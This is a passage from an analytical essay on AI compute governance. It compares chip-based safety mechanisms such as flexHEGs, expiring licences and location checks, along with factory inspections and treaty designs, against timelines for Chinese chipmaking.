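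Their argument also works better against criminals than against a rival state. Aarne and Petrie expect malicious groups to get small numbers of uncontrolled chips, and think stronger intelligence services and police could cope. A state with its own 7 nm-class fabs could make far more. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing in their scheme could stop a country with independent chip production from making uncontrolled chips, and that the scheme's members would have to keep renegotiating which chips the rules cover. Governing the frontier is therefore probably enough only if the rival agrees to take part, or if the leader's defences do improve faster than the rival's models.

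Barnett thinks that governments wanting to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict research that makes training more efficient, as well as restricting computing. One method would be to keep track of the relatively few researchers who can advance the field and interview them regularly. He admits that other states would find it hard to verify that a government had no secret programme.

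Automated research would make such limits much harder to enforce, because there would be fewer people to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automation could also speed up algorithmic progress. The effect on a rival with fewer chips would depend on who got the new methods. If they spread freely and *a* rose to 50, a rival five years behind with a tenth as many chips would need only about a year to match any given ability. If the leader used its larger supply of chips to discover better algorithms and kept them secret, each year of secrecy would add about eleven months to the rival's delay.

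## Would safety rules built into chips outlast control of the factories?

Safety rules built into chips would probably not outlast control of the factories unless the countries outside that control also accepted the rules. If chip designers started work at the end of 2026, they could have the necessary circuits in most of the world's AI chips by 2032 to 2034. China probably won't have commercial EUV production by then. But SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips since 2022, and the United States and its allies can't make it add an off-switch. The rules could therefore cover most, but not all, AI computing for some years. To keep them in force longer, governments would need an agreement that lets each side inspect the other's factories.

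### Chips that run only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose hardware that would run only programs that come with a formal proof of safety. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program can't break a written specification, such as a requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The chip would check every step and run the program only if the whole proof held. Computer scientists call software of this kind proof-carrying code.

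The scheme works because proofs are much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one can take an enormous search. The time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length, and a checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, and people would need to trust only the checker and the specification.

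The leading AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned as huge numbers of adjustable values, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider them too messy to verify easily. They expect AI tools to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove things about that code. If the conversion failed, a chip that required such proofs would block nearly every leading model. Published estimates of how long chip enforcement would take to develop cover circuits that check licences or keep records, but not this conversion, which could take much longer.

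The proposal also assumes that every maker of powerful hardware takes part. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global industry standard and a legal duty on all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware, and in their scenario chip factories would not sell processors without safety checks. They rank AI processors and the factories that make them next in urgency after nuclear weapons and dangerous biology laboratories. They argue that a malicious user couldn't make an openly released model break the limits of the hardware it must run on. That is true only if the model can't run on other hardware, because even a mathematically certain proof protects people only from programs on chips that check it.

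Their longer-term plan extends to drones, robots and DNA synthesis machines. Many of the chips in this equipment are made on mature nodes, so the plan would have no chokepoint there.

### Rules that can change and licences that expire

A less demanding design puts a second, smaller processor beside the AI chip to check whether the chip follows the rules. An early description, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), specifies that this processor should be able to run general-purpose programs, so that regulators can change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, calls the devices flexHEGs.

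Ansari describes a design in which a second processor sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that pass to and from the AI chip. It can count the chip's calculations or log which data a developer used for training, then produce a record that a regulator can verify. Aarne and Petrie explain that a government could use the device only to collect these records and punish owners who refuse to provide them. Alternatively, the device could block forbidden work itself.

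How much control of the factories a government needs depends on how many chips must carry the device. It could require the device only on chips exported to customers it distrusts. That would work only if the government had control over the seller and the customer could not buy a comparable chip elsewhere. A worldwide limit on AI training is much harder, because every new data-centre AI chip must carry the device, so every country that makes such chips has to agree.

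Expiring licences need even less hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes security blocks made from standard circuit components, which existing factories could produce. According to Ansari, a chip would contain thousands of these blocks, each holding an allowance that falls as the chip runs. A valid licence tops up the allowance, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. In a milder version, a chip without a licence would slow to 1% of its normal performance.

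An expiring licence built into a chip gives the issuer leverage after the sale, as long as the chip's designer and maker must follow the issuer's rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, explicitly relies on the most advanced AI chips being supplied by a few allied countries. Chips from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which is outside that group, would include a licence circuit only if China wanted one, and China would then control the licence keys.

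### When the rules could be in force

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years. With four more years for deployment, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The table compares those dates with the ones for Chinese production.

| Date | Rules built into chips | Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | – | SMIC begins shipping 7 nm-class chips |
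| End of 2026 | Development starts | – |
| Late 2027 | – | SMIC reaches the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, if it keeps its two-year pace |
| Mid-2028 | Earliest finished mechanism | Government target for the first working chips from a Chinese EUV machine (2028) |
| End of 2030 | Latest finished mechanism | Date that people close to the EUV project consider more realistic (2030) |
| Mid-2032 | Earliest wide deployment | – |
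| End of 2034 | Latest wide deployment | – |
| 2036–2037 | – | Commercial EUV production, at the pace ASML managed |

The rules would arrive one to five years before commercial Chinese EUV production, but about a decade after SMIC's first 7 nm-class chips. Whether they come in time depends on which chips are dangerous enough to need them. A scheme that only has to cover the world's best processors has a few years to spare, but if it has to cover every chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made at 7 nm, it is already too late to rely on denying China the means to make them.

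These dates allow time for engineering and replacing old chips, but little for governments to pass laws, agree on a common design and decide who holds the keys. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares such a regime with the one for nuclear energy, which took decades to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, agreed on its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. If AI governance took thirteen years from the end of 2026, it would be ready at the end of 2039, by which time China might already have its own commercial EUV production.

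But governments don't have to wait for the finished design. CNAS suggests starting with firmware, the basic software stored on a chip. Firmware could add an early form of licence to exported chips. The next stage would be hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, so that inspectors could find violations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG study, also describes firmware and software changes as the fastest to deploy, though they rely on the limited security of existing hardware.

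Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million. This would help find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't control what their owners do with them.

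Another option is to put the monitoring equipment in the data centre and leave the chip as it is. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, for example by installing purpose-built verification hardware. Such hardware would reduce the need to control chip factories, because the same equipment could monitor chips from any country. But the host country would have to agree to let inspectors into the data centre.

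### The equipment already in use

A rule for new chips would not affect chips already made. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and that developers may still be using the same hardware after that. It concludes that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would probably need to be in wide use by 2027 or sooner to reach their full potential. A programme starting at the end of 2026 would miss that date, since even the fastest development would not finish until mid-2028.

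A simple model shows how long old equipment would stay in use. Suppose that each unit lasts L years, that yearly sales multiply by r, and that from some date every new unit has the safety feature. After t years, the share of working equipment without the feature is:

share = (r^(L−t) − 1) ÷ (r^L − 1)

If sales are constant, this becomes (L − t) ÷ L. The table applies the formula to three kinds of equipment, using assumed lifetimes and growth rates for illustration. Sales of AI processors are measured in computing power and double every year in this example.

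| Equipment | Assumed life | Assumed sales | Share without the feature after 4 years | After 10 years | Last old unit retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 6 years | double yearly | 5% | none | 2034–2036 |
| Cars | 15 years | constant | 73% | 33% | 2043–2045 |
| Industrial controllers | 20 years | constant | 80% | 50% | 2048–2050 |

The last column assumes that all new units have the feature as soon as development finishes, between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. This is optimistic for cars and controllers, because nobody has published a comparable development plan for them. Rules for such equipment would take a generation to cover every machine, and by then many more countries could be making chips as good as today's best.

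AI processors are replaced much faster, but the 5% is misleading because it is a share of a total that would have grown sixteenfold in those four years. About three-quarters of the computing that existed when the rule began would still be running. Barnett raises the same problem with chips that governments have lost track of. Even if most chips are easy to find, the rest may be enough for a large secret training run.

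Slow development also leaves more old chips behind. If the stock doubled every year from the end of 2026, it would be nearly three times as large by mid-2028, when an 18-month programme would end, and sixteen times as large by the end of 2030, when a four-year programme would end. The longer programme would leave almost six times as much uncontrolled computing power, which may matter more than the two and a half years of delay.

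Belfield is less worried about old chips, arguing that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. A company cut off from new supplies therefore soon can't compete at the frontier. This is a good argument if a government only wants to stay ahead, but old chips can still help a rival reach a particular capability.

Governments could also deal with old chips directly. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by a recall of some chips to fit them with flexHEGs. They expect the census to reach most data-centre chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own the vast majority. They would probably exempt gaming processors, which are too scattered to recall. A government could do all this even after chipmaking had spread, because it doesn't require a chip factory, but the owners'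 governments would have to cooperate.

### Is the window closing?

Ansari argues that developing and deploying safety mechanisms built into chips would take about as long as manufacturing stays concentrated enough to impose them. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and off-switches, are the least developed. Inspections and export controls are ready now, but they can't show what a chip has computed. If factories spread before the built-in mechanisms are ready, nobody might have the power to require them, even if the designs are good.

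This argument is weakest on the length of the window, because it oversimplifies the problem by assuming a single window for all advanced chips. Ansari cites assessments that place China's chip industry anywhere from generations behind recent Western designs to close to parity with them. The argument's timing seems about right for EUV-made chips, which China might begin producing commercially a year or more after the rules were widely in place. For 7 nm-class chips, the window has already closed.

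Barnett rates losing track of new chip production and losing track of existing chips as both "difficult" for governments to reverse, though he thinks new production would be considerably easier to track. He classes a state's refusal to accept international inspections as reversible. A government that rejects a treaty today might accept one after an AI disaster, but it couldn't easily recreate a world with three advanced chipmakers. He therefore recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated now, and at a minimum sending chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to comply with a future inspection regime.

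Once chipmaking at a given node has spread to more makers, it is probably hard to concentrate again. Engineers don't forget a process, and a government that has paid for a fab for security reasons is unlikely to close it at a foreign government's request. But each new node has had fewer makers than the last, so concentration can return at the next one. Rules that apply to the newest chips could therefore regain some of their leverage with each new generation, while rules covering every chip above a fixed performance level could not.

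Barnett also warns that nobody can say in advance how much spread would be too much, and so advises governments to act early. But tighter controls also bring Chinese toolmakers more customers and could shorten the window. Acting early is safest for lithography, where those toolmakers are furthest behind.

Belfield, writing in 2024 before either of the others, made the strongest case that there is plenty of time. He reported that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away", and he thought the supply chain was unlikely to become less concentrated in the foreseeable future. It took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several of its companies still have near-monopolies and high profit margins despite rivals' efforts. He also compared it with the nuclear industry, where each of the goods covered by the main export control group has 6 to 59 manufacturers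 worldwide. By contrast, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

However, a worldwide rule built into chips could fail before China becomes self-sufficient in chipmaking. China is probably many years from making chips without imported machines, but SMIC can already make AI chips without the required feature on the ASML machines it has. Belfield's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the United States and its allies could limit SMIC's output for a long time, particularly if they stopped servicing those machines. That would keep the uncontrolled share of the world's computing small, but it would also encourage China to replace the machines sooner.

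He also argues convincingly that the rules need to cover very few chips. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of chips made below 7 nm, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

### Using licences after a rival has its own chips

Some designs could survive the loss of control because they give a rival a reason to take part. An expiring licence does this only while the licensed chips are clearly better than the alternatives. Suppose a Chinese chip costs twice as much per calculation as a licensed foreign one. A company that cared only about cost would buy the Chinese chip if it expected a refused licence to take away more than half of the foreign chip's working life. If the expected loss were smaller, most companies would probably buy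 the foreign chip. An army might not, because the issuer would be most likely to refuse the licence during a conflict, when the army needed its chips most.

A licence keeps commercial buyers inside the scheme longer than military ones, even though military buyers may be more dangerous. Each refusal also makes the next buyer more cautious. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down their nuclear facilities remotely. States would find a foreign off-switch much harder to accept than inspectors.

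Governments could reduce the fear of a foreign off-switch by sharing control of licensing. In the flexHEG proposals that Ansari reviews, a licence could require approval from every government in a group or from a majority of them. If approval had to be unanimous and China were a member, it could block licences for American data centres as easily as the United States could block licences for Chinese ones. That would give China a strong reason to join, but any member could stop everyone's AI training by withholding its approval. With majority voting, no single country could do that, but China might expect its rivals to outvote it and prefer to stay outside. No one has yet built a prototype of such a system.

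### Rules with review dates

Regular reviews let governments adjust a scheme before it fails. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" for stopping the largest training runs. Because better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit on computing outdated, they suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit. They also point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computing threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

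The same method could deal with the spread of factories. A treaty could require a review whenever chips made outside it supplied more than, say, 5% of the world's AI computing power. Members could then extend the treaty to the new producer, raise the performance level at which the rules apply, or drop rules that no longer work. A fixed review every five years would be simpler. If the rules were widely in place by mid-2032, the first review would fall in mid-2037, about when China might have commercial EUV production.

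One weakness of reviews is that they give countries a chance to leave. A country that had built up its own chip industry since signing would have a stronger bargaining position at the review. If it wanted looser rules, the others would have less to offer it in return for keeping the existing ones.

### Inspecting the factories

Factory inspection is the design that depends least on chokepoints. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that registers chip factories, some chipmaking machines, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would visit factories at random to check that they were not making unregistered AI chips, and would confirm that each registered machine was still on its declared production line. At the factories that make flexHEG processors, each major group of countries could keep a representative on site. Different organisations would make the devices and test them.

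Countries that distrust each other could each design and make their own security processor, and every AI chip would have both. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither side could secretly give its own chips an advantage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The spread of chipmaking would help this design, which would work better if both sides had chip industries.

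Inspectors would not need to examine every device. If they test a random fraction p of all devices, and n devices fail to meet the standard, their chance of testing at least one of those is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Factory inspectors who checked one in every 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 bad ones. They would almost certainly catch a batch of 10,000, roughly the minimum number of processors needed for a frontier training run. But their chance of catching a batch of ten would be only about 1%, and a few processors are enough to run a model that someone else has trained. Factory inspections are therefore much better at stopping secret training than at stopping the use of a stolen model.

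Sampling also works only on production that inspectors know about. An undeclared advanced fab would be hard to hide because it would be large and use a lot of electricity, and Ansari reports that methods for monitoring fab construction are technically ready. Checking what a known fab makes is harder. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) evaluated existing safeguards from chip design through manufacturing. They found that no single technique gives enough protection and recommended several layers of checks.

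### Why a rival would agree

Inspections require the consent of the country that owns the factory, and the proposals differ in how they expect to get it. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, relies on withholding chips. Members would track their chips, audit suppliers, require security features, and refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agreed safety standards. He thinks the group would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The main reward for joining is access to chips, which becomes less valuable to a rival as its own chips improve.

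A treaty with a rival that makes its own chips would have to offer that rival something else, most plausibly the right to carry out inspections of its own. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. Each side wanted to know what the other was doing. China might accept inspectors in SMIC's factories if its own inspectors could visit the fabs and data centres that serve American AI companies.

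The United States and its allies might find that hard to accept. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete on process secrets, and a foreign inspector could learn some of them. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. Chipmakers would have a similar complaint, and would also worry that inspectors might pass their secrets to SMIC. Checking finished chips would reveal less than watching them being made.

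A country with its own factories could still leave the treaty and start making chips without the device. The Chinese producer in the earlier illustration made between 0.7 and 3.5 million working AI chips a year, depending on yield. After the country left, the producer would need two to three months to process its first new wafers, then ten days to eight weeks to make 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. At Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips a year for Huawei, the whole process would take eight or nine months.

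Inspectors would probably notice the change early, so the other members would have a few months to respond. They could refuse licences for the foreign chips the country still used and stop servicing its imported machines. Both threats would be serious for China today. Once China had good immersion DUV machines and enough AI chips of its own, the main penalty for leaving would be that the other members stopped following the rules too.
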